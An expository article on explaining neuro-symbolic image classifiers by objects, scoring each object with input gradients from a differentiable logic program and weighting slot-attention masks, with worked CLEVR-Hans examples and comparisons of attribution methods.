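# Explaining a classifier's decision by objects: input gradients aggregated over object masks

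## What does it mean to ask which object drove a classification?

An object-level explanation of an image classifier gives each object in a picture a score for its part in the decision. It suits classifiers that first list the objects in the scene with their probable properties and then compute the class from that list. For example, a picture might show a large cube, a large cylinder and a small sphere. The class rule is "there is a large cube and a large cylinder", and the model puts the picture in the class. Anyone who knows the rule would say that the cube and the cylinder drove the decision and that the sphere had nothing to do with it. An object-level explanation should reach the same answer from the model's own computation, giving the cube and the cylinder high scores and the sphere a score near zero. Coloring each object's region of the image by its score produces a heatmap.

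The rule comes from CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-rendered scenes that Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting presented in *Right for the Right Concept* (2021). They criticized the more common kind of heatmap, which assigns a number to every pixel, and compared it to a child who points at something but cannot say why it is relevant. If the heatmap highlights a cube, the cube's shape, size or color might have mattered, and someone who wants to correct the model needs to know which. A classifier that works from a list of objects has separate inputs for "object 1 is a cube" and "object 1 is gray", so an explanation can give each of these its own number. An object heatmap colors each region by a single number per object, so it shows which object mattered, but the reader has to go back to the list to see which property did.

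Pixel maps can also fail to show objects. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) prints a gradient map for the class "gazelle" and notes that the animal is not visible in it. Summing gradients over object masks fixes the outlines in advance, but requires trusting whatever part of the model drew them.

### A perception network and a reasoning module

Stammer and colleagues write the classifier as two functions. A perception network $h$ takes the image $x_i$ and returns a table of object properties, $\hat z_i = h(x_i)$, with values between 0 and 1. A reasoning module $g$ takes the table and returns the class scores, $\hat y_i = g(\hat z_i)$. The reasoning module has no access to the pixels, so any information about the cube must reach it through the table.

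In their model, $g$ is a Set Transformer, a neural network for unordered sets. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues, 2023) describes NEUMANN, a system for the same scenes that uses a differentiable logic program for $g$ instead. Such a program is a set of if-then rules evaluated with smooth arithmetic so that derivatives exist. Both systems first train the perception network on scenes with labeled objects, then train the reasoning module separately.

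The split also divides the explanation into two steps. The first finds which entries of the table mattered to $g$, and the second uses $h$ to locate the corresponding objects in the image. Neither step checks whether the table is correct. If the perception network misclassified a cylinder as a cube, the scores would still faithfully describe how $g$ used the table, including its entry for a cube that does not exist.

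### How slot attention yields a mask

The perception network has to supply an object mask for the second step, a map of how strongly each image position belongs to a given object. Both systems get their masks from slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020).

An ordinary convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one per position. Slot attention then computes a fixed number of additional vectors, called slots, each meant to represent one object. The slots are initially drawn at random from a common distribution. In each round, the module compares every position with every slot, divides each position among the slots according to how well they match, and updates each slot with the weighted average of the features assigned to it. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.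 *When Slots Compete* (2026) likens the procedure to a learned version of soft k-means clustering, with the slots as cluster centers.

Stammer and colleagues give the resulting attention map for image $x_i$ as

$$B_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{D'}}\; k(F_i)\, q(S_i)^{T}\right) \in \mathbb{R}^{P \times K}.$$

$F_i$ holds the image features at $P$ positions, and $S_i$ holds the $K$ slots. The learned linear maps $k$ and $q$ bring both to vectors of the same length $D'$, so that their product contains one match score for every pair of position and slot. Dividing by $\sqrt{D'}$ is a fixed scaling. $\sigma$ is the softmax, which exponentiates a set of numbers and divides each by their sum. Here it runs over the slots, so the $K$ values at every position add up to one. For example, if a position on the cube has match scores of 4, 1 and 1 with three slots, the softmax turns them into about 0.91,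 0.045 and 0.045. Researchers say that slots compete because one slot's share of a position can only grow if the others' shares shrink. Each column of $B_i$ belongs to one slot and, laid out as an image, serves as the mask of that slot's object.

A model can learn object masks without hand-drawn outlines. Locatello and colleagues trained one model only to predict the properties of objects, and its attention maps separated the objects anyway. The maps scored 78.0% against the true segmentation on the Adjusted Rand Index, where random grouping scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100%. The masks are decent but not sharp. The score was computed at a resolution of 32 × 32 and the masks were enlarged for display, so the edges in a heatmap are less precise than they look. In a related model trained to reconstruct images, slot attention usually spread the uniform background over all the slots, so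 a mask may also give small weights to pixels far from its object.

The order of slots is arbitrary. "Object 1" may refer to the cube in one run and the cylinder in the next, so the reasoning module must not depend on slot order. There are often more slots than objects, so the property-prediction model also outputs a score for whether each slot holds an object.

An attention map shows which positions fed a slot, but not whether the class depended on that slot. The sphere's mask is as sharp as the cube's, regardless of which object affected the class. Locatello and colleagues wrote that more work was needed to establish how useful attention coefficients are for explaining a network's overall predictions. In an object heatmap, the mask gives only the object's location, so the brightness has to come from the reasoning module.

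### Probabilistic facts and rules

A logic program receives the table of properties as probabilistic facts. Each fact is a statement about particular objects, called a ground atom, with a value from 0 to 1, for example `shape(obj1,cube)` with the value 0.90. NEUMANN's CLEVR-Hans vocabulary has eight colors, three shapes, two sizes and two materials, so each object has fifteen property facts. Shindo and colleagues count 165 facts per scene, which covers ten possible objects and a few auxiliary statements. By comparison, the 128 × 128 pixel color image that their perception network receives has 49,152 input values.

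Rules over these facts look like this:

```
positive(X) :- in(O1,X), size(O1,large), shape(O1,cube).
```

The sign `:-` reads as "if" and the commas read as "and". Words with a capital letter are variables and the others are fixed names. So the line says that image X is positive if there is an object O1 in X that is large and is a cube. The rule for the scene at the start needs two objects, and NEUMANN found it from labeled pictures:

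```
ch1(X) :- in(O1,X), in(O2,X),
          size(O1,large), shape(O1,cube),
          size(O2,large), shape(O2,cylinder).
```

To apply a rule, the program assigns an object to each variable, and each such assignment is called a grounding. With two different objects per grounding, this rule has six groundings in a scene of three objects and 10 × 9 = 90 in a scene of ten, the number Shindo and colleagues report for CLEVR-Hans. The program multiplies the values of the facts within each grounding, then combines the products with a soft disjunction, a smooth version of "or" that stays close to the largest value. In the example scene, the grounding with the cube as O1 and the cylinder as O2 has the largest product. Each of the other five requires something false, such as the sphere being a cube, so their products are close to zero.

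The word "probabilistic" applies only loosely here. Shindo and colleagues list as a limitation that their system's arithmetic has no link to an established probabilistic semantics. The class score works as a degree of support between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.73 does not mean that the rule holds with 73% probability.

### The gradient as the effect of a small change

The input gradient is the list of derivatives of the class score with respect to each input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats it as a counterfactual of infinitesimal size: if input $i$ rises by a tiny amount $\delta$ and all else stays put, then

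$$f(x + \delta e_i) - f(x) \approx \delta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

where $e_i$ marks the $i$-th input.

Suppose the perception network assigns 0.95 to each of the two size facts in the winning grounding and 0.90 to each of the two shape facts, the `in` facts are fixed at 1, and we ignore the other groundings. The score is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.731. The derivative with respect to `shape(obj1,cube)` is the product of the other three values, about 0.812. If the value of that fact rose from 0.90 to 0.91, the score would rise by about 0.008.

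The derivative of 0.812 is not the fact's share of the credit for the score, because the four derivatives (0.812 twice and 0.770 twice) add up to about 3.16, more than four times the score. The fact with the lower value also has the higher derivative, since a fact's own value does not enter its derivative. The network's confidence is lower for the cube's shape than for its size, so a small increase in the shape fact would raise the score more than an equal increase in the size fact.

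### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

"Which object drove the decision?" can mean at least three things: which object the output is sensitive to, which object contributed to it, or which object would change it if removed. Explanations often shift between these meanings, even though the answers can differ.

The derivative explains how a classifier's output would change, but not its current value. Samek, Wiegand and Müller illustrate this gap between sensitivity and contribution in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map highlights the flowers because changing those pixels to uncover more of the bird would raise the rooster score, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

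Objects can behave like the flowers. If a large sphere replaces the large cylinder in the example and `shape(obj2,cylinder)` falls to 0.02, the score drops to about 0.016, so the picture is no longer in the class. The derivative with respect to that fact is still 0.812, because it depends only on the other three facts. The sphere would get a high importance score because it lacks only one property that the rule requires.

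Measuring contribution means dividing the output among the inputs. The numbers assigned to the inputs, called attributions, are usually required to be complete, which means that they add up to the output minus the output at a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains the difference between an input's contribution and the effect of changing it with a model of two investments, where another unit of money in the second returns about ten times as much as in the first. An investor deciding where to put new money needs to know this ratio, but it doesn't show where the present capital came from. If the first investment already holds a hundred times as much money as the second, most of the capital comes from the first.

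Completeness alone does not determine a unique attribution, because it is one equation with as many unknowns as there are inputs. Infinitely many attributions satisfy it, so further conditions are needed to choose one (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, 2024). *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no map with one number per input can satisfy both completeness and even a weak requirement of local sensitivity.

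Removal means taking the cube away and measuring how the score changes. It sounds like the simplest of the three and is close to what most people mean by "drove", but it requires deciding how to represent an absent cube in the model's input. Wang and colleagues note that removal also adds noise, so the score may fall because the feature is gone or because the altered input is unusual. Removal is cleaner with a list of facts than with pixels, because one can set every fact about the cube to zero without leaving a hole in a picture. Redundancy also complicates removal. If the scene held a second large cube, removing the first would hardly change the score, even though the rule requires a cube.

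The example gives a different set of numbers for each question. The table measures contribution with integrated gradients, which averages the derivative for each fact along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in the fact's value. When the baseline sets all four facts to zero, each fact receives a quarter of the score.

| Question | Cube | Cylinder | Sum over both |
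|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: derivative for each fact | 0.770 (size), 0.812 (shape) | 0.770 (size), 0.812 (shape) | 3.16 |
| Contribution: integrated gradients, both facts together | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.731 |
| Removal: fall in score with the object's facts at zero | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.46 |

Only the contributions add up to the score. The removal effects count the score twice, because the rule needs both objects and fails if either is removed. All three give equal values to the cube and the cylinder, and zero to the sphere, which is not part of this grounding. In this simple case, the choice of question changes the size of the numbers but not the ranking. In other cases the ranking can change too. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an input can change a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero where the function is locally flat.

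The two central systems measure different things. Shindo and colleagues use the plain derivative, noting in a footnote that they do not multiply it by the input's value, so their heatmaps show sensitivity. Stammer and colleagues apply integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, which measures contribution. Both methods produce a picture of bright objects on a dark background, and viewers cannot tell from the picture alone whether it shows sensitivity or contribution.

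## How are gradients turned into object scores and a heatmap?

NEUMANN makes a heatmap in four steps. The perception network gives every fact a value, the logic program computes the class score from those values, a backward pass finds the derivative of the score with respect to each fact, and the largest derivative among an object's facts sets the brightness of that object's mask. The scene with the large cube, the large cylinder and the small sphere is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the perception network uses three slots and returns these values for the facts that the rule can use:

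| Object | large | cube | cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the cube) | 0.95 | 0.90 | at most 0.05 |
| 2 (the cylinder) | 0.98 | at most 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 3 (the sphere) | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 |

The program contains only the cube-and-cylinder rule, with a weight of 1.

### From fact values to a class score

Most facts come from the perception network's table of properties, which also holds three position values for each object. Relations between objects need an extra function. For example, *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) builds game-playing agents on the same kind of reasoner and computes `closeby(obj1,obj2)` from the distance between the two objects. The CLEVR-Hans rules use no relations.

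NEUMANN stores the program as a graph with a node for every fact, including the statement `ch1(img)` that the picture belongs to the class, and a node for every grounding of a rule. Edges run from the facts to the groundings that use them, and from each grounding to the fact it supports. A grounding of the example rule uses six facts (two `in` facts and four properties) and supports one, so it has seven edges.

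Each grounding node multiplies the values of its facts. The class node then combines the products with a soft disjunction, for which Shindo and colleagues chose the log-sum-exp function:

$$\mathrm{softor}^{\gamma}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \gamma \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(x_i/\gamma).$$

The smoothing parameter $\gamma$ is positive, and the result is between 0 and $\gamma \log n$ above the largest $x_i$, so a small $\gamma$ keeps the function close to the maximum. At $\gamma = 0.01$, the soft disjunction of ninety zeros is 0.045, which is close enough to "false" for a classifier.

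Writing $x_j$ for the value of fact $j$, $g$ for a grounding and $w_g$ for the weight of its rule, the class score after one pass through the graph is

$$y = \gamma \log \sum_g \exp\!\left(\frac{w_g v_g}{\gamma}\right), \qquad v_g = \prod_{j \in g} x_j.$$

In the example, the grounding with object 1 as the cube and object 2 as the cylinder has a product of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.92 ≈ 0.771, with both `in` facts equal to 1. The other five groundings have products of at most 0.0024. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the first grounding contributes $e^{77}$, or about $3 \times 10^{33}$, to the sum, while each of the others contributes a little more than 1. The soft disjunction therefore returns 0.771. With a much larger $\gamma$, such as 1, the same six products would give a score of 1.97, which is outside the range from 0 to 1.

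The weight of 1 is realistic. NEUMANN learns weights for many candidate rules at once, but Shindo and colleagues found that after training on these scenes, a single rule held nearly all the weight. They kept only that rule for each class and used those rules for their heatmaps. A lower weight would shrink all the derivatives in the example by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

One pass is enough here because the rule derives the class directly from properties. Programs that reason in stages need more. For the Kandinsky patterns, a set of pictures made of flat colored shapes, the program first derives that two objects have the same shape, then uses that conclusion in the class rule on a second pass. Each pass also combines a statement's old value with its new one by soft disjunction. The soft disjunction of two equal values is slightly higher than either, so a second pass in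 the cube-and-cylinder scene would raise the score by about 0.01 without changing the derivatives.

### Reading the gradient from one backward pass

Every operation in this calculation has a derivative, so the chain rule connects the class score to each fact value. Shindo and colleagues write the gradient as

$$\mathbf{e}_{atoms} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial \mathbf{x}^{(0)}_{atoms}} = \frac{\partial \mathbf{x}^{(T)}_{atoms}}{\partial \mathbf{x}^{(0)}_{atoms}} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial \mathbf{x}^{(T)}_{atoms}},$$

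where $\mathbf{x}^{(0)}_{atoms}$ holds the fact values that come from the perception network and $\mathbf{x}^{(T)}_{atoms}$ holds the values after $T$ passes. The last factor is simple. The class score is itself one entry of $\mathbf{x}^{(T)}_{atoms}$, so this factor is 1 for that entry and 0 for all others. The remaining factor contains the reasoning.

For one pass, it works out to

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{g \ni j} \pi_g\, w_g \prod_{\substack{k \in g \\ k \neq j}} x_k, \qquad \pi_g = \frac{\exp(w_g v_g/\gamma)}{\sum_h \exp(w_h v_h/\gamma)}.$$

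The sum runs over the groundings that use fact $j$, and the product over the other facts in each. The soft disjunction gives each grounding a share $\pi_g$ of the gradient, and the shares add up to 1. In the example, the winning grounding has a share of almost exactly 1 and the other five have about $10^{-34}$ each, which leaves these derivatives:

| Fact | Value | Derivative of the class score |
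|---|---|---|
| `size(obj1,large)` | 0.95 | 0.811 |
| `shape(obj1,cube)` | 0.90 | 0.857 |
| `size(obj2,large)` | 0.98 | 0.787 |
| `shape(obj2,cylinder)` | 0.92 | 0.838 |
| `in(obj1,img)` and `in(obj2,img)` | 1 | 0.771 each |
| every fact about object 3 | various | 0 |

Facts about color and material have a derivative of exactly 0 because the rule does not mention them. The zeros for object 3 are rounded, and they depend on the soft disjunction. Suppose the sphere were large, so that only its shape kept it from being a large cylinder. Within the grounding that pairs it with the cube, the derivative for the missing cylinder shape would be about 0.81. The sphere would still score zero, because the soft disjunction passes the whole gradient to the grounding that contains the real cylinder.

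Automatic differentiation software computes the derivatives for all 165 facts of a CLEVR-Hans scene in one backward pass. It records each operation on the way from the facts to the score, then applies the chain rule through the record in reverse. Nudging each fact separately and recomputing the score would take 165 extra evaluations. Shindo and colleagues assign the same complexity to the forward and backward passes in their running-time analysis, so an explanation takes about as much computation as running the reasoning module once more. NEUMANN also uses this method during learning, when it scores all candidate rules at once with a backward pass to the rule weights.

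Getting the gradient out of the software requires a small trick. PyTorch, the library behind NEUMANN, normally keeps gradients only for variables that the user created directly, and discards those for intermediate results. The fact values are intermediate results, since the perception network computes them from the image. Shindo and colleagues therefore create a dummy variable $\mathbf{z}_0$ of the same shape, fill it with zeros and add it to the fact values before the reasoning starts:

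$$\mathbf{x}^{(0)}_{atoms} \leftarrow \mathbf{x}^{(0)}_{atoms} + \mathbf{z}_0.$$

Adding zero leaves the classification unchanged. A small increase in an entry of $\mathbf{z}_0$ has the same effect on the score as an equal increase in the corresponding fact, so the two derivatives are identical. After the backward pass, the program reads the gradient from $\mathbf{z}_0$.

### Why the least certain fact gets the largest derivative

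As in the earlier example, the derivatives follow the opposite order to the values. For a product $v = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_m$ with no zero factor,

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_j} = \prod_{k \neq j} x_k = \frac{v}{x_j}.$$

All facts in a grounding share the numerator $v$, so the fact with the smallest value has the largest derivative. In the example, the derivative for `shape(obj1,cube)` is 0.771 / 0.90 ≈ 0.857.

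The rule treats all four properties equally, including the cube's shape and size, and fails if any of them is false. The spread from 0.787 to 0.857 comes entirely from differences in the perception network's confidence. Ranking the facts required by a single rule by gradient therefore puts those with the lowest confidence first.

The effect can be large. If the cube's shape had a value of 0.50 instead of 0.90, perhaps because another object partly hid it, the class score would fall to 0.428. The derivative for the cube's shape would stay at 0.857, but the derivative for the cylinder's shape would drop from 0.838 to 0.466, even though nothing about the cylinder had changed.

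Multiplying each derivative by the fact's value would remove these differences. Since $x_j \cdot v/x_j = v$, every fact in the winning grounding would get 0.771, and the cube and the cylinder would get equal scores. Shindo and colleagues skip this step for simplicity, so a reader who takes the derivative as the fact's share in the decision will overrate facts that the network recognized with low confidence.

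None of the derivatives can be negative. NEUMANN's rules are definite clauses, in which positive conditions lead to one positive conclusion, and they are evaluated with products of non-negative values and soft disjunctions, which never fall when an input rises. Evidence against the class therefore has no direct effect on the gradient. For example, if object 1 looked slightly more like a sphere, that would ordinarily count against the class, but the derivative for `shape(obj1,sphere)` is zero because the rule doesn't include spheres. Each derivative measures the effect of changing one fact while the others stay fixed, even though a real object that looks more like a sphere must look less like a cube.

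### From facts to an object score

Counting its `in` fact, each object has sixteen facts of its own. Shindo and colleagues reduce them to one object score by taking the largest derivative. If $j_1, \dots, j_m$ are the positions of the facts about object $i$ in the full list, the score is

$$\phi_i = \max(\mathbf{e}_{atoms}[j_1], \dots, \mathbf{e}_{atoms}[j_m]).$$

Object 1 gets 0.857 from its shape, object 2 gets 0.838, also from its shape, and object 3 gets 0. When one grounding of one rule dominates, as here, an object's score equals the class score divided by the probability of the object's least certain required fact. The cube (object 1) is slightly brighter in the heatmap than the cylinder (object 2) because its shape probability is lower, 0.90 compared with 0.92.

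The text around this equation calls $\phi_i$ the "maximum probability" of the facts about the object, but the equation takes the maximum of their derivatives. The journal version has the same mismatch. Implementing the text would produce a very different heatmap. If the perception network recognized the small sphere well, `size(obj3,small)` might have a value of 0.97, and the sphere would be as bright as the cube and the cylinder. The heatmap would then show which objects the network recognized with confidence, whatever the class rule was. The equation is the version to follow because it fits the stated purpose of highlighting only the objects that affected the result.

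Other ways of combining the derivatives, such as adding them, would make the score depend on how many of the object's properties the rule mentions.

A relation involves more than one object. For one Kandinsky pattern, NEUMANN learned a rule that requires only that two objects be close to each other. The rule's one informative fact is `closeby(obj1,obj2)`, and both objects get the same score from it if the fact counts for each object it includes. For another pattern, a single fact states that five objects lie on a line. The published heatmaps cover only the CLEVR-Hans rules, where every property fact concerns a single object, so there is no need to decide how several objects share a fact's score.

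### From object scores to a heatmap

The last step multiplies each object mask $\mathbf{M}_i$ by its object score and adds the results:

$$E(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \phi_i \cdot \mathbf{M}_i.$$

Because the mask values at each position add up to 1, the heatmap is a weighted average of the object scores at every position, and its brightest point can never exceed the largest score. For example, suppose an object's own slot takes a share of 0.91 at a position on that object, and the other two slots take 0.045 each:

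| Position | Shares of slots 1, 2 and 3 | Heatmap value |
|---|---|---|
| On the cube | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.82 |
| On the cylinder | 0.045, 0.91, 0.045 | 0.80 |
| On the sphere | 0.045, 0.045, 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Background, shared equally | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.56 |

The sphere is nearly dark, as it should be. But if the slots divide the background equally, it gets the average of the three object scores and is far brighter than the sphere. With ten slots, eight of which score zero, this average would fall to 0.17. A bright background in such a map comes from how the slots divide the picture and does not mean that the background affected the class. Masks that leave out the background, or a slot that absorbs it, would avoid the effect.

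An earlier heatmap by Stammer and colleagues used the same masks but did not weight them. They added up the masks of all objects with at least one attribution above a chosen threshold. In their system, a user could also select objects by hand. Weighting the masks removes the need to choose a threshold, but it also shows differences in brightness that may come only from the perception network's confidence, such as the small difference between the cube and the cylinder.

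The gradient itself goes no further back than the facts. The perception network is differentiable too, so one could continue the chain rule to the pixels, using

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial p} = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial p}$$

for a pixel value $p$. That would produce an ordinary pixel map. NEUMANN's heatmap omits the second factor and takes the location from the mask instead. If the left edge of the cube is brighter than the right edge, the reason is that slot 1 took a larger share of the positions there. It doesn't mean that the left edge mattered more to the decision. Likewise, if the perception network recognized the cube by its shadow, the heatmap would still light up wherever the mask lies and give no hint of the shadow's role.

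It is easier to recover which property mattered, because the individual derivatives are available before the maximum reduces them to one number. Delfosse and colleagues stop at these derivatives and don't draw a heatmap. In their game Getout, an agent has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding an enemy. For one moment in which the agent moved right, they computed the derivative of the action's value with respect to every fact. The largest derivatives included those for the facts that the agent did not have the key and that the key was to its right. Together, these facts give a readable reason for the move. A heatmap of the same moment would have highlighted the agent and the key without showing how they were related.

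Delfosse and colleagues also computed input gradients for a neural network that played from the same object descriptions. The largest gradients were 1.22 for the key's horizontal position, 1.21 for the key's horizontal velocity and 1.10 for the enemy's vertical velocity. The agent's own horizontal position did not rank near the top, although it is needed to tell which side the key is on. They conclude that the logic program gives better explanations, but one moment of one game is weak evidence for that. The order of the gradients also depends on how the inputs are scaled, because positions and velocities have different units. Facts are easier to compare because they all run from 0 to 1.

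### The published heatmaps

Shindo and colleagues show their heatmaps next to the original pictures for three CLEVR-Hans rules:

- a large cube and a large cylinder
- a small metal cube and a small sphere
- a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere

They report that the maps highlight the objects named in the rule and, for the first rule, no others. This is the only evidence they give for the heatmaps. They did not remove the highlighted objects to see whether the class score fell, count how often the maps highlighted the right objects across the test set, or compare the maps with those from another attribution method.

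The examples show that the parts work together. The perception network found the objects, the masks covered them, and the program returned gradients that matched the rule. But the examples provide little information about how well the method finds causes in harder cases. As the worked example shows, the formulas already imply that in a scene with one matching pair of objects, those two get high scores and the rest get almost none. A failure would have pointed to a perception error or a programming mistake.

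The three rules are also favorable cases. Each one requires two objects with fixed properties, and the second and third differ from the first mainly in how many properties they list. The second rule requires a small metal cube and a small sphere, so it lists three properties for the cube and two for the sphere. This imbalance doesn't matter when taking the maximum, because each object's brightness then depends on only one fact. Two objects that can satisfy the same part of a rule would be a harder test because they divide the gradient between them.

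### Which reasoners can supply the gradient, and at what cost

The procedure requires a reasoning module that returns derivatives with respect to the facts. Shindo and colleagues compare NEUMANN with two other systems that connect neural perception to logic. DeepProbLog passes neural network outputs to ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language. It compiles each query into a circuit, computes exact probabilities, and can differentiate them. FFNSL (Feed-Forward Neural-Symbolic Learner) converts the perception output into weighted examples and learns rules from them by symbolic search. Its solver, CLINGO, has discrete inputs and outputs.

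| System | Result of reasoning | Derivatives for the facts | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEUMANN | value from 0 to 1 | yes, from one backward pass | GPU, many pictures at once |
| DeepProbLog | exact probability | yes | CPU, a new circuit for each query |
| FFNSL | discrete answer | no, needs separate code | CPU |

Input gradients cannot, even in principle, explain FFNSL's decisions, because its answer is discrete. The answer stays the same under almost every small change in the input and jumps at a few points, so its derivative is either zero or undefined. A user can still explain a decision by reading the rule and checking which objects satisfy it, but this takes extra programming and gives a yes or no for each object instead of a graded score.

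Shindo and colleagues say that DeepProbLog could produce the same explanation as NEUMANN, but too slowly for large sets of images. They measured inference time on the training images (20,000 for each Kandinsky pattern and 9,000 for each CLEVR-Hans class) and stopped any run after 1,000 seconds. NEUMANN was the fastest of the three systems on every task. On the pattern that requires five objects on a line and a matching pair among them, DeepProbLog ran out of time with only 20% of the data (4,000 images).

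These times are for classification. Shindo and colleagues did not time the explanations, though a system that is slow to compute a score will also be slow to differentiate it. Part of the gap comes from hardware. NEUMANN builds its graph once and sends batches of 200 pictures through it on a GPU, while DeepProbLog constructs a circuit for each query on a CPU. The difference may not matter when explaining a single picture, but it does when computing explanations during training, for instance to penalize a network whenever its explanations point to the wrong features.

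DeepProbLog takes longer, but its output has a clearer meaning. It is the probability that the rule holds, given the probabilities of the facts, so its gradient describes how that probability would change. NEUMANN's score can't be interpreted this way. The two systems would give nearly the same result in the worked example, because one grounding contributes almost all of the value and both systems multiply the values of the facts within it. Their results can differ when several groundings have high values, because an exact probability rises with each additional way to satisfy the rule, while NEUMANN's soft disjunction stays close to the maximum grounding value.

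Older differentiable reasoners, including some by the same group, can also supply gradients, but they need more memory. They store the links between facts and groundings in a table with a cell for every possible combination, whereas NEUMANN's graph stores only the links that exist. For the Kandinsky pattern with a red triangle, Shindo and colleagues report a size of 4,079 for the graph and 130,410 for the table. For a pattern with seven objects, the table did not fit on one GPU.

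The same steps could work with other reasoning modules, as long as each input belongs to a known object. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) also combines slot attention with differentiable logic, but its model learns to find objects without labels and turns each slot into a string of binary values before the logic begins. One could group the gradients at the logic module's inputs by slot and use them to weight the object masks from the model's image decoder. The model also filters and sorts its slots, so the program would have to track which mask belongs to which input. The heatmap would not come with a readable list of facts, because no single bit stands for a named property such as "cube".

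## Which choices in the aggregation change the answer?

NEUMANN's heatmap gives each fact the plain derivative of the class score, and each object the largest derivative among its facts. Other choices, such as dividing the score among the facts, adding up each object's facts, or switching whole objects on and off, can change which object is brightest for the same classifier and picture. Such disagreements are common among attribution methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean an identical ranking).

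### Three attributions for one conjunction

In the running example, the winning grounding multiplies four property facts and has a value of 0.771. If we hold the two `in` facts at 1 and ignore the other groundings, three common attributions give these numbers:

| Fact | Value | Raw gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `size(obj1,large)` | 0.95 | 0.811 | 0.771 | 0.193 |
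| `shape(obj1,cube)` | 0.90 | 0.857 | 0.771 | 0.193 |
| `size(obj2,large)` | 0.98 | 0.787 | 0.771 | 0.193 |
| `shape(obj2,cylinder)` | 0.92 | 0.838 | 0.771 | 0.193 |
| Sum | | 3.29 | 3.08 | 0.771 |

Gradient times input is each derivative multiplied by the fact's value. The score is a product of the facts, so it is linear in each fact when the others are fixed, and gradient times input is exactly the fall in the score when that fact drops to zero. Every fact is necessary, so each removal lowers the score by the full 0.771, and the four falls add up to four times the score. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) describes this as a common pitfall of removing features. The effect can be too large or too small, depending on whether the feature combines with the others like "and" or like "or".

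Integrated gradients avoid the overcount. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define them for an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The integral averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the factor in front is the distance that input $i$ travels. Suppose the baseline sets all four facts to zero. At the point $\alpha$ on the line, every fact has $\alpha$ times its final value. The derivative for fact $j$ is the product of the other three facts, $\alpha^3 v/x_j$, where $v$ is the full product of 0.771. Therefore

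$$\mathrm{IG}_j = x_j \int_0^1 \alpha^3\, \frac{v}{x_j}\, d\alpha = \frac{v}{4} \approx 0.193.$$

The quarters add up to the score, as completeness requires. This holds for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, because the changes along a path add up to the total change from one end to the other.

In the full program, the baseline sets every fact to zero, but the soft disjunction of the six groundings still gives a score of 0.01 × log 6 ≈ 0.018. The attributions therefore add up to 0.753, and each of the four facts gets 0.188.

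The facts get equal shares, whatever their values, because each appears in the product with the same power. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that when inputs appear with different powers, each gets a share equal to its power divided by the sum of the powers. A fact that enters a calculation twice therefore gets double the credit of one that enters once. This could happen in the Kandinsky pattern that requires a red triangle near an object of another shape and color. If the program derives "different shape" by multiplying the two objects' shape facts, the triangle fact enters once directly and once through the comparison.

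Terminology can hide the difference between the last two columns of the table. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) uses "sensitivity" only for the gradient and "saliency" for both gradient times input and integrated gradients. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) calls the choice between gradient and gradient times input the primary question, and chooses gradient times input because it measures a feature's marginal effect. In a conjunction of four facts, though, each fact's marginal effect is four times its share of the credit.

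Computers usually approximate the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations were usually enough to approximate it within 5%, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in the score. This check is useful even with four facts, where their formula overstates each fact's attribution by about 10% with 20 evaluations and by less than 1% with 300.

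For a conjunction, integrated gradients from a zero baseline can also be computed with one backward pass. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that they equal gradient times input divided by $k$ if multiplying all inputs by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$. For the four-fact product, $k$ is 4. This shortcut generally doesn't apply to a whole program, because rules of different lengths have different values of $k$ and the soft disjunction doesn't scale in this way.

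### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. A table of zeros meets both conditions for the rules here, but it describes objects with no size, shape or color, which no picture contains. Sundararajan and colleagues accept a similar baseline for text, a vector of zeros that does not correspond to any word.

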